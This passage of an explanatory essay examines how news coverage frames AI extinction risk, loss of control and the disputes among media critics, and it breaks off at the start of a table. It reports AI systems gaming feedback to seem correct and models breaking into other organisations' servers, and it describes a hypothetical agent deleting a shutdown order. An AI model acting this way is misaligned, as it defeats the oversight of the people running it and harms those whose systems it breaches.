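# How journalism and documentaries shape public understanding of AI extinction risk and controllability

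## What the warnings say and how coverage can influence an audience

Some developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and some scientists who study it, warn that it could escape human control and even kill everyone. Most people know this warning from news reports, television interviews, films or online videos rather than from researchers' papers. Journalists and film-makers therefore have considerable influence over which version of it the public knows. Critics disagree about how well they have used that influence, and researchers disagree about how much the coverage changes people's beliefs.

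The best-known version of the warning is one sentence long. On 30 May 2023 a large group of scientists and executives signed a statement that called reducing the danger of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that hosts the statement, lists the signatories in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders from Meta had not signed. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers explained that people find it difficult to voice concern about the gravest risks, and that they hoped a succinct statement would open up discussion. The statement suited that purpose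 well, but it doesn't explain how AI would kill anyone, how soon, or how likely this is.

### The claims behind the warnings

The reasoning behind that sentence runs in three steps, and people who accept the first two can still reject the last.

Hardly anyone disputes that developers are building AI agents and that these agents are becoming more capable. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by itself, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. When a user describes a fault in a program, a chatbot suggests a repair, while an agent opens the files, changes them, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again.

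The next claim is that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that such systems stay under control. Engineers do not write an AI model's behaviour line by line. They train the model by adjusting a very large set of numbers until its outputs score well, and then find out how it behaves. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes two ways training can go wrong. Sometimes the score is a poor measure of what the developer wanted. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing people that the answers were correct, but no better at giving correct ones. Other times the system learns the wrong lesson. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot in a game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Bengio and colleagues call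 alignment, the work of making a system's goals match people's intentions, an open scientific problem.

People who warn about AI extinction risk argue that a highly capable system with a goal nobody intended could do catastrophic damage and resist correction. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for this. The system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must have deployed it with enough access to do harm. Some experts consider human extinction a plausible result, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

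In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that no current system had the necessary abilities at the necessary level. Part of their evidence was soon out of date. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, and days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. According to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), a story by Alex Veiga of the Associated Press, some observers pointed out that people had disabled some of the guardrails in these cases. The incidents are therefore better evidence of what the models can do than of what a system with all its guardrails in place would do.

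Reporters often blur four ideas that are distinct in this reasoning. Extinction risk is the possibility that AI causes the death of all humans. Existential risk is a wider category that also includes a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but never again make important decisions. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. How bad that is depends on the system. A program that copied itself around the internet faster than anyone could delete it would count, even if its main effect was to raise electricity bills. In deliberate misuse, the AI does what its user asks, and the danger comes from the user's aims. A group that made a pandemic virus with an AI system's help could kill a great many people without anyone losing control of the system.

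Misuse and loss of control need different remedies. A developer can fight misuse by training a model to refuse certain requests and by checking who its customers are, but neither measure does much about a system that has stopped obeying its developer.

The ABC7 story shows how easily the ideas merge. Veiga sorted doomsday scenarios into two kinds, an AI that controls people and an AI used by a rogue state or other malicious users, which is a fair division. A few paragraphs later, Veiga asked how reasonable it is to fear that AI could cause a cataclysm or the downfall of civilisation by either route, and answered that no one knows. This answer covers at least four separate questions, and the evidence differs among them.

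Specialists have not agreed on what counts as loss of control either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats a deliberate human decision to release a highly autonomous system as one route to it, though that could equally be classed as misuse. Another route it lists is a gradual shift of economic, cultural and governmental influence to AI systems, without any moment of escape. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that the phrase "loss of control" already appears in California's Senate Bill 53 and in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, although policymakers lack a shared understanding of what it means.

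The terms "p(doom)" and "present harms" also come up often. A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to AI leading to catastrophe. People differ on which catastrophe they mean and by when, so two people who both say 10 per cent may hold very different views. Present harms are the damage AI does now, such as bias, fraud, false information and job loss.

### How a report can influence its audience

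Suppose that a company tests a new AI agent before selling it. The testers set the agent a long job of sorting records and, halfway through, send an order to stop. The agent deletes the order and finishes the job. The company publishes the result and postpones the launch by a month. Three newspapers cover this invented event under three headlines:

- AI agent blocks its own shutdown in safety test
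- Failed test costs US company a month as Chinese rivals close in
- AI "shutdown" scare is marketing, says professor

Even when coverage is accurate, both its wording and its amount can influence readers. The effect of the amount of coverage on which issues people consider important is called agenda-setting. *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (McCombs and Shaw, 1972) tested for this effect during the 1968 American presidential campaign. McCombs and Shaw asked 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet firmly chosen a candidate, what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also categorised by topic the coverage in the nine newspapers, magazines and television news programmes that supplied almost all of the town's political news. The emphasis that prominent stories gave to the main issues correlated at +0.967 with the emphasis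 that voters gave them, where +1 is a perfect match. In 18 of 24 comparisons, voters' priorities matched the news as a whole better than they matched the news about their preferred party, which counts against the idea that people notice only what suits their side.

McCombs and Shaw cautioned that a correlation does not prove influence. They had compared a group's combined answers with the overall coverage of a handful of issues. Editors may have been following their readers, or both may have been following events. Later experiments addressed this objection. For *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* (1982), Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder edited newscasts so that some viewers saw extra stories on a chosen problem, and those viewers generally came to rate the problem as more important.

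If all three newspapers lead with the failed test for a week, more of their readers should come to see AI as an important issue, including readers of the paper that called the story marketing.

How readers understand the issue depends on framing. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines this as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them stand out, so as to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge those responsible and what to do about it. Under the first headline, the problem is a machine that resists people, the likely culprit is a company that builds what it cannot control, and regulation looks like the natural remedy. Under the second, the problem is the lost month, the threat is rivals, and the remedy is speed. This is a race frame, which presents AI development as a contest that a company or country must win, and it makes the safety test look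 like a setback. Entman stressed that a frame depends on what it omits as much as on what it includes. Readers of the second paper, for example, may never learn what the agent did.

Entman cited an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky as evidence that presentation alone can change a choice. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, which also comes to 200 on average. With this wording, 72 per cent chose the certain option. When Kahneman and Tversky described the same options by the number of deaths (400 for certain, or a two-thirds chance of 600), only 22 per cent chose it.

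Such a shift is a framing effect, a change in an audience's opinion that comes from which aspect the message stressed. News frames are rarely so pure. The three headlines do not put one fact into different words; they pass on different facts, so someone who reacts differently to each may be reasoning perfectly well. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007) described the process with a simple sum:

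attitude = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + vₙwₙ

Each v is how good or bad a thing looks to a person in one respect, and each w is the weight the person gives to that respect. In this model, framing works by shifting the weights. A reader may believe all along that AI agents are bad for safety and good for the economy, and still go from opposing them to supporting them because a headline brought the economy to mind.

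Audiences usually encounter more than one frame. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) use Chong and Druckman's "loudness hypothesis", according to which the more frequent frame tends to shape opinion. They contrast a "social progress" frame, in which AI solves problems and improves life, with a "Pandora's box" frame, in which it runs out of control. They found the social progress frame in 55 per cent of coverage from March to October 2020 and the Pandora's box frame in 33 per cent. If the hypothesis is right, that coverage should have made its audience more favourable to AI.

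The third headline mostly affects whom readers believe. Few of them could inspect the test themselves, so they judge the people who talk about it by their credentials, what they stand to gain, and whether other specialists agree. A journalist supplies most of that information by choosing whom to quote and how to introduce them. The professor might study AI agents or advertising. The company's engineers know the most about the test, but they also profit if the public thinks their product is powerful.

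The 2023 statement relied on the same kind of judgement, since it offered names instead of an argument. Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war* (2023) described it as "effectively confirming" fears that Elon Musk and others had already voiced, but a list of signatures can confirm only that eminent people are worried, not that they are right.

Quoting one worried expert and one unworried expert does not guarantee fair coverage. False balance means giving opposing views equal standing when the evidence for them is unequal. Journalists learned to watch for it when covering climate change, where they could find out which view the evidence supported. Experts disagree about what the evidence shows on AI extinction risk, so either side can accuse a reporter of false balance.

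### Direct experience as a counterweight

These effects should be stronger when the audience has few other sources of information. In *The Variable Nature of News Media Influence*, Zucker (1978) argued that the news influences opinion more the less obtrusive an issue is, meaning the less people encounter it in their own lives, and the less time it has been prominent. Zucker found agenda-setting effects for pollution, drug abuse and energy, but not for unemployment or the cost of living, which people experience directly. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so on Zucker's account the subject should be especially open to media influence. Fiction also supplies some of what people lack in experience. Brewer and colleagues note that news stories often draw on film portrayals of AI. Among the most famous is Skynet, the defence system that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films.

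However, AI itself is no longer remote. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a review of 251 studies, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) argue that people form their views of AI partly through their own encounters with it, and that media and political narratives also play a role. Someone who uses a chatbot every day can compare a headline with their own experience. Zucker's second condition also suggests that coverage has less influence, because AI risk has now been in the news for years.

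That experience may not carry over well to more autonomous systems. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters, and sees it sometimes invent a fact, learns something about how useful and how unreliable AI is, but very little about what an autonomous agent might do with access to a company's servers. Some users may dismiss the warnings after seeing a silly mistake, while others may take them more seriously after an impressive answer. Biały and colleagues found that studies of public attitudes had almost entirely neglected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a broad range of intellectual tasks, so it is unclear from the research they reviewed which reaction is more common.

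### Chronology

- 1951: The mathematician Alan Turing predicts that AI will eventually take control from humans.
- 1968–1999: *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) gives cinema a murderous computer. *The Terminator* (1984) and *The Matrix* (1999) follow with machines at war with humanity.
- 2014: The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk warn publicly that AI could threaten human survival.
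- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety publishes the statement on extinction.
- November 2023 to February 2025: Governments discuss AI at summits in Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris, while extinction makes fewer headlines.
- 2026: *The AI Doc* and other documentaries bring the argument to cinemas.
- July 2026: OpenAI and then Anthropic disclose that their models hacked into other organisations. Meta reports a similar case in August.
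- 12 September 2026: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for slower development, days after two former Anthropic safety researchers complained publicly that existential threats get too little attention. Amodei warns that, without more work on safeguards, AI agents acting as a swarm could seize control of the internet within six to twelve months. Sam Altman of OpenAI also favours a slower pace that weekend.
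- 16 September 2026: RNZ's *Why is everyone talking about AI and the end of the world?* (2026), an explainer from New Zealand's public broadcaster, describes a debate that has reached "warp speed" within days, and reports that President Donald Trump has dismissed anti-AI rhetoric as "sick".

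## Three criticisms of the coverage

Some critics think journalists exaggerate the danger of extinction from AI, and others think they play it down. A third group thinks journalists describe AI in terms that suit the companies selling it, so even alarming stories about all-powerful machines help those companies. All three criticisms predate the warnings of September 2026, though each group found new support in those warnings.

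Each criticism mixes claims about AI with claims about journalism. Newspapers show whether reporters asked for evidence and whom they quoted, but not whether AI could kill everyone. Surveys and experiments can show what audiences went on to believe.

### The coverage exaggerates the danger

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has studied public debate about technology for two decades, makes the fullest case for this view in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. It runs roughly as follows:

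1. People pay more attention to threats than to good news, and news organisations compete for attention, so they favour frightening stories about AI.
2. Nobody yet knows what advanced AI will do, so a prediction of extinction is speculation, whoever makes it.
3. Reporters pass these predictions on as disinterested expertise. They rarely mention the movements that developed them or the donors who pay for the work.
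4. Audiences therefore think the danger is greater and better established than it is.
5. Frightened voters and politicians accept drastic measures that they would otherwise reject.
6. Therefore the coverage exaggerates the danger, and bad policy follows.

Most of Weiss-Blatt's evidence for the appeal of frightening stories concerns readership. Steve Rose of *The Guardian* said in 2023 that a piece on the worst AI scenarios had attracted five times as many readers as one on the best. Ian Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the *Financial Times* website on the day it appeared. These are a few popular articles among a great many, and what people click on is only indirect evidence of what editors choose to print. Weiss-Blatt also cites a British analysis from early 2023, in which just 13 per cent of headlines were about helpful or otherwise positive uses of AI. That suggests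 gloomy coverage, but gloomy headlines may have nothing to do with extinction.

Weiss-Blatt thinks the coverage lacks context about two overlapping movements, rationalism and effective altruism. Rationalists, who gathered around online forums such as LessWrong, want to improve human reasoning, and several of their leading figures see advanced AI as a threat to everyone's survival. Effective altruists try to find where money and effort do the most good, and many of them reason that even a small chance of extinction justifies heavy spending now. Weiss-Blatt credits three donors (Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried) with the growth of hundreds of organisations devoted to AI risk, and complains that reporters seldom name them. For example, Weiss-Blatt wants stories about the Future of Life Institute's lobbying for strict rules to mention that it received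 more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021.

Telling readers who pays a speaker is good practice in any story that rests on someone's word. It helps them decide how far to trust the speaker, but it doesn't show that the speaker's reasons are wrong or the warnings exaggerated. Weiss-Blatt partly accepts this, and asks reporters to put the warnings in context rather than denounce them. Funding also explains less about Hinton and Bengio, who earned their standing through technical work.

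In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Gary Marcus (2026) argues that journalists too rarely separate expertise from speculation. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, was responding to the television appearances of Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic with a series of posts accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Marcus thinks Coxon's time at OpenAI and Anthropic, about three years in total, qualified him to say what people at those companies believe, but not how machines would kill everyone. A reporter who made this distinction would treat the posts as good evidence of opinion inside the two companies, but as much weaker evidence of whether AI will cause human extinction.

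The argument is also in tension with itself. If nobody knows what advanced AI will do, then a reporter who calls extinction a fantasy is speculating too. To show that coverage exaggerates the danger, a critic needs some independent idea of how large the danger is. Otherwise the critic can only claim that reporters sound more certain than their sources' evidence allows, a narrower complaint that is much easier to test.

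The policy premise has the same difficulty. Weiss-Blatt lists proposals ranging from ordinary law, such as legal liability for developers, to air strikes on data centres. Whether any of them is an overreaction depends on how great the danger is. Weiss-Blatt also notes that governments proposed strict AI laws soon after the headlines of 2023, but ChatGPT had reached the public a few months earlier, so the headlines may not have prompted the proposals.

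Weiss-Blatt regularly criticizes Tristan Harris, a former technology designer who now campaigns for safer technology. In *7 Ways AI Media Coverage is Failing Us* and related posts, Weiss-Blatt (2023) accused Harris of "panic-as-a-business" over his presentation *The AI Dilemma*, partly because it used dubious survey figures. In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, Weiss-Blatt also mocks a *New York Times* opinion piece in which Harris and two co-authors wrote that "we have summoned an alien intelligence". Harris thinks the public has heard too little about AI risk.

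### The coverage plays the danger down

Harris shares this complaint with Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and with two campaigning organisations, ControlAI and the Existential Risk Observatory. Their argument, put together from several of their statements, is this:

1. Many of the people who know most about AI sincerely believe that it could soon surpass human abilities and might then kill everyone.
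2. They may be wrong, but a warning with that backing and those stakes deserves serious and sustained reporting.
3. Reporters instead dismiss it as science fiction or a publicity stunt, or cover it for a few weeks and move on.
4. Most voters and politicians depend on the media for such news, so they remain unaware of the danger.
5. A society cannot stop a race that it doesn't know about.
6. Therefore the coverage plays the danger down and leaves the public unable to respond.

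Shakeel Hashim states the premise about reporters most clearly in *The media reckons with AGI*. Hashim edits the publication *Transformer* and directs grants at Tarbell, which funds reporting on AI. In a set of predictions for 2025, Hashim wrote that most journalists respond to talk of imminent human-level AI with "an eyeroll and a scoff", while people inside the companies are sincerely trying to build it and expect to succeed. Hashim compares this with how journalists spent decades giving doubters equal time after the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate in 1988 that man-made climate change was under way.

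The climate comparison is a good reason not to laugh at a warning just because it sounds outlandish, but a weaker reason to report the warning as established, since AI experts still disagree. Hashim doesn't claim otherwise, and mostly asks for more reporters, more scrutiny of governments and a public debate about a technology whose direction a few companies now decide alone.

The Existential Risk Observatory counted seven articles on AI and existential risk in Dutch national print media in 2021, excluding two it had placed itself. On the day of the extinction statement in 2023, CNN (2023) observed that the news media were not echoing the experts' alarm with similar urgency. Yet Weiss-Blatt describes the same months as a flood of doomsday stories. Both could be right, since there was far more coverage than before, but it was still a small part of the news and calmer in tone than people who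 think everyone may die.

By March 2026 the complaint had shifted to attention span. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's introduction to a podcast interview with Soares, recalls the bills and open letters of a few years earlier, then says "we moved on" to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties.

There are some figures on the public's ignorance. Existential Risk Observatory, which counted the Dutch articles, asks Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a hundred years, and counts as aware anyone who mentions AI, robots or computers. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share rose from 7 per cent in December 2022 to 24 per cent in December 2025 and 34 per cent in 2026. With 300 respondents per survey, the latest rise is too large to be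 explained by sampling error alone. But the question measures something narrower than awareness, because a respondent who has read a great deal about AI risk and still thinks nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid are likelier counts as unaware. The organisation says that the 34 per cent figure means little on its own. It puts more trust in the upward trend, which it tentatively attributes to faster progress in AI and to heavily reported "rogue AI" incidents in the summer of 2026.

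That trend complicates the argument, because if media attention raised awareness, the media were already doing at least part of what these critics ask. The claim that the public is unaware of the risk became even harder to defend in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Coxon's posts drew more than 110 million views and that millions of people discovered that leading researchers routinely put odds on human extinction. One person can account for several views, and viewing a post doesn't mean understanding the argument. Still, the discovery supports the critics' account of the years before, because it means that millions of people hadn't known this.

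Some of these critics put part of the blame on their own allies. Reporters can hardly convey a warning that the people they interview avoid giving. Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's lobbying plan, argues in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026) that most laypeople and policymakers have never heard of extinction risk, while policy organisations, worried about seeming respectable, act as though their task were to persuade people who already know about it. ControlAI likewise describes most of the public and most decision-makers as "still in the dark". In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to the book, Soares objects to advocates who believe in extinction risk but talk about job loss or terrorism because those concerns seem easier for people to accept. Soares thinks audiences detect the evasion, and recalls a dinner where visitors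 raised the danger of AI-assisted terrorists and an elected official replied that he feared a superintelligent AI that could wipe everyone out and might exist within three years.

Harris suggests that people will act once they know about the risk, which goes further than Soares's premise that they cannot act without knowing. On *Your Undivided Attention*, a podcast from his organisation, the Center for Humane Technology, Harris cites *The Day After* as a model for the documentary *The AI Doc*. More than 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, in one night in 1983. In another episode, Harris says the main reason for inaction is that "we don't have collective clarity". His view is a prediction about psychology and could easily be false.

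### The coverage accepts the companies' terms

Emily Bender, a linguist, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, have argued for years that coverage of all-powerful AI serves the firms that make it. They were two of the authors of "Stochastic Parrots", a critique of language models that led to Gebru's departure from Google in 2020. When the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in AI development, its authors responded by condemning the letter's "fearmongering" and "AI hype", as Marketplace recounts. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna developed the case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* and later in a book, *The AI Con*. The argument goes:

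1. AI companies gain when customers, investors and governments believe that their products are enormously powerful, and no product sounds more powerful than one that could end humanity.
2. The systems on sale are pattern-matching programs built from large data sets, and have no such power.
3. Reporters repeat what the companies say about their products without demanding the evidence that such extraordinary claims need.
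4. Attention and regulators' time are limited, and a company can respond to a distant threat far more cheaply than it can repair the damage it does now.
5. Therefore the coverage advertises the product, hides present harms and leaves the companies in control of what happens next.

Bender and Hanna list concrete present harms: wrongful arrests, expanding surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography, and routine discrimination in housing and criminal justice. In the version of their article that the Deccan Herald reprinted, they accuse corporate laboratories of using "pseudoscientific research reports" to steer regulators towards imaginary scenarios, and recommend scholars and activists whose work goes through peer review.

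An article in The Wire Science argues that a company might prefer the imaginary scenarios because reducing present harm takes staff and money, which shareholders dislike. The market had recently rewarded technology companies for dismissing members of their privacy, security and ethics teams. The author predicted that action against extinction would amount to white papers, workshops and donations to friendly laboratories, a "pittance" by comparison. That was a fair guess at the time, but it fits 2026 less well. OpenAI temporarily paused training of its most advanced models that year, and such a pause costs a company much more than a workshop does.

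The premise that current systems lack the power has held up least well over time. If an agent breaks into another company's servers, the break-in is real whether or not the agent works by pattern matching. But the argument doesn't need this premise. A company may profit from talk of its product's power even when the product is powerful, and a reporter who covers only that power will still miss the wrongful arrests.

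The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote *Empire of AI*, criticises corporate power but does not dismiss long-term fears about AI. Hao told Weiss-Blatt that these fears grow out of "real short-term worries", which will intensify if nobody deals with them now. On that view, a reporter who investigates surveillance or discrimination is also covering the beginnings of the larger problem. Bender was less accommodating in a series of posts about a news report, writing that artificial general intelligence "is not a thing" and putting the burden of proof on anyone who says it is.

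*Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* notes that critics such as Gebru, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and Nick Clegg have argued, mostly in popular media, that the extinction story distracts from current problems, but that scholars have rarely examined such scepticism rigorously. Clegg used to run global affairs at Meta, and a large technology company could also find it convenient to say that people worry too much about extinction.

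### Whether the warnings are marketing

In September and October 2026, writers of very different politics called the new warnings a sales technique. On the left, Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who say their work could end humanity are also saying that it matters more than anything else and deserves unprecedented investment. Michael Serazio's *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) made a similar point in the business press. Paris Marx's *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) argued that stories of escaping agents attract press coverage and impress investors, and that the companies' effect on the environment is the greater threat. Critics call this "criti-hype", which Ioan Marc Jones defines in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026) as exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the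 power of a technology. Jones criticises journalists most, saying they repeat round numbers such as a 10 per cent chance of extinction and seldom ask where they come from.

The charge can mean that the people issuing the warnings don't believe them, or that the warnings make money regardless of what anyone believes. The accusation of insincerity is weak, at least as a general explanation. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote in support of Coxon that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade. Coxon said that executives tone down their fears for the press. In February 2015, months before OpenAI existed and years before it had anything to sell, Sam Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Even Marcus and Bender, who think the fears are misguided, accept that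 many people at these companies hold them.

It is easier to argue that the warnings are profitable. Marcus contends that a decade of them has made the leading companies richer and more powerful, with investors adding billions every time. But nobody has separated the effect of the warnings from that of the products, which were improving and selling throughout. A caption in Seymour's article points out that the warnings haven't hurt business, which is true but doesn't show that they helped. If talk of extinction reliably sold AI, more of the people who sell it would presumably join in. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies the chips and has profited enormously from AI, dismisses "doomsday narratives", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wants companies to move as fast as possible.

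Critics also accuse AI companies of exaggerating risks to win regulation that would keep out competitors. According to Afshan Hussain (2026), in *Who's afraid of 'rogue AI'?*, a *New York Post* investigation claimed that OpenAI and Anthropic had oversold "rogue AI" incidents for this purpose. Dmitri Bolt (2026) made much the same charge in *AI Experts Say That the 'Rogue AI' Scare Was Overblown*, published on the conservative site Townhall. Regulation is known to have this effect in other industries. If a law required every developer to pay for a $10 million safety audit, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1% of it on the audit, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend all of it. Even a sensible law could therefore leave the large company with fewer competitors.

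The timing of the disclosures looks to Hussain like a planned campaign. Hugging Face reported the break-in on July 16, 2026, OpenAI said on July 21 that its models were behind it, and Anthropic made its own disclosure on July 30. The dates can be explained at least as well without a campaign, because the victim spoke first and OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet for long afterwards. Hussain's sources make a stronger argument when they say that the Hugging Face case looked less like a machine waking up than like a failure to secure a testing environment. That criticism is about how people describe the incidents, and it is embarrassing for the companies.

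The record on regulation is mixed too. In 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed binding safety duties on the largest developers. By September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for regulation and independent tests before release. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), Garance Burke of the Associated Press asked what they stood to gain, and pointed to the American midterm elections and the companies' coming stock market listings. Experts and former government evaluators told Burke that the companies appeared to be seeking public favour and a chance to set the terms for their own safety protocols. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had called for regulation for several years. The immediate result was an agreement on voluntary steps rather than a barrier to small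 firms. The companies and President Trump signed it at the end of September, and Anthony Izaguirre writes in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) that it largely lets the companies police themselves.

The main reply to all these criticisms is that many of the people who warn have left the companies or never worked for them. Izaguirre, also of the Associated Press, reported on a New York City Council hearing on 5 October 2026. Former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind testified that the firms are racing to build something they don't know how to control, and Coxon told the council it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control". Current staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta testified that their systems were already improving people's lives and that they were focused on safety. If talk of catastrophe were simply good for business, one would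 expect to hear it from current employees.

One hearing is a small sample, and the chief executives had sounded alarming themselves the previous month. Leaving a company also doesn't make someone neutral, since a former employee can still own shares or build a new career on the warning. Former employees disagree with one another, too. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told Burke that the discussion had returned to existential risk and neglected dangers that exist today, such as military AI systems that already kill people. Reporters have good reason to say who pays a speaker, but they should also examine the warning itself, since a company can profit from a warning that is both sincere and correct.

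### Where Weiss-Blatt and Bender agree and disagree

Critics who say the coverage exaggerates often sound like those who say it serves the companies. Weiss-Blatt and Bender both think reporters are far too credulous about extinction and want them to demand evidence. They also blame the same movements. In Next Big Idea Club's *Beyond the Hype*, which summarises *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna trace talk of p(doom) to "unseemly ideologies" that include effective altruism and rationalism, the two that Weiss-Blatt wants reporters to identify. Weiss-Blatt has long complained, as they do, that the panic distracts people from real problems.

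Weiss-Blatt disagrees with Bender and Hanna about who holds the power. Weiss-Blatt thinks the donors and campaigners who want to halt AI development hold it, and fears heavy-handed laws, including surveillance of computers and a ban on models that anyone can download. Bender and Hanna think the companies hold it. They want regulation aimed at present harms and fear that talk of extinction will divert it. Both sides would have politicians stop worrying about superintelligence, but their advice conflicts on whether to pass more laws or fewer.

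The critics differ most sharply over AI optimists and pessimists. Weiss-Blatt writes that optimists build AI while "doomsayers" try to stop them, and that the two "are not the same." Bender and Hanna think the two groups are fundamentally alike, according to a review of their book in Scroll.in, because both have a religious faith in the technology and so leave its makers in charge. Some of Weiss-Blatt's own evidence fits Bender's view better. To show how far the movements reach, Weiss-Blatt quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. He wrote in 2024 that the site's ideas had clearly influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. If he is right, people who warn about AI and people who build it have been reading the same website, and some belong to both groups.

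They also disagree about how negative the coverage is. Weiss-Blatt says that gloomy depictions of AI have far outweighed hopeful ones. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* discusses Weiss-Blatt's work but reports that, according to several studies, coverage as a whole is led by industry and far from dominated by negative angles. The claims may describe different things, since coverage can include a few famous stories about doom and many more routine ones about new products.

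Like Bender, Soares thinks the companies are behaving recklessly and that outsiders should restrain them. Like Weiss-Blatt, he considers the campaign to stop AI development a serious political force, though he is part of it. He also accepts that job loss and bioterrorism are real problems, but argues that solving them would do little about superintelligence. Bender would agree that the two sets of problems need different remedies, but fears that work on superintelligence will replace work on more immediate problems.

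All three camps accuse journalists of false balance, but a reporter who satisfied one of them would annoy the other two. Hashim points to climate reporting that gave doubters too much room. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, objects to a film that places the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li alongside Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author. Bender complains of "both-sides-ing" in reports on existential risk.

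### The questions of fact

Much of this disagreement is about values or about AI itself. Five parts of it are about the coverage and its effects, and the critics expect different things on each.

- What do the media report? If Weiss-Blatt is right, threats and extinction should take up a large share of AI news. Soares's side expects extinction to be rare outside brief bursts, and Bender's side expects company announcements to dominate. The answer may well depend on whether researchers count headlines or whole articles, and on which months they choose.
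- Who speaks? Weiss-Blatt expects to find campaigners whose funding goes unmentioned, Hashim expects journalists who scoff, and Bender expects executives. Researchers can count the people quoted in a sample of stories and check how reporters introduce them.
- How accurate is it? A story can quote everyone correctly and still mislead, for instance by turning a probability of some catastrophe into a probability of extinction, or a badly secured test into a machine's escape. Karl Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, says the press spent weeks telling people that software had gained human-level awareness, a far stronger claim than most of those who warn actually make. Whether reporters made it, or only critics heard it, is something that a careful reading of the stories can settle.
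- What does it do to beliefs? Weiss-Blatt's argument needs coverage to frighten people well beyond what they would otherwise think. Alfour's needs ignorance to be the main obstacle, so that information alone changes minds. Both would be in trouble if audiences mostly shrugged, or if they grew suspicious of the speaker instead.
- What does it displace? Bender and Shoker assume that attention to extinction comes at the expense of attention to present harms, an assumption known as the distraction hypothesis. Hao's remark suggests that one worry may feed the other. Soares fears displacement in the opposite direction, with deepfakes and job losses crowding out superintelligence. Experiments can test this on individual readers, though a newsroom with too few reporters may face a trade-off that its readers do not.

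## What the news reports about AI risk and whom it quotes

Little of the news about AI concerns extinction, at least in the years for which anyone has counted. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles on AI, published by 168 news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find the articles that report an actual or predicted harm from AI and to summarise each harm in a sentence. Two of them sorted 1,060 of these summaries into categories by hand, and GPT-4o sorted the rest. The final set contained 16,312 articles that report at least one harm.

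| Kind of harm | Share of these articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
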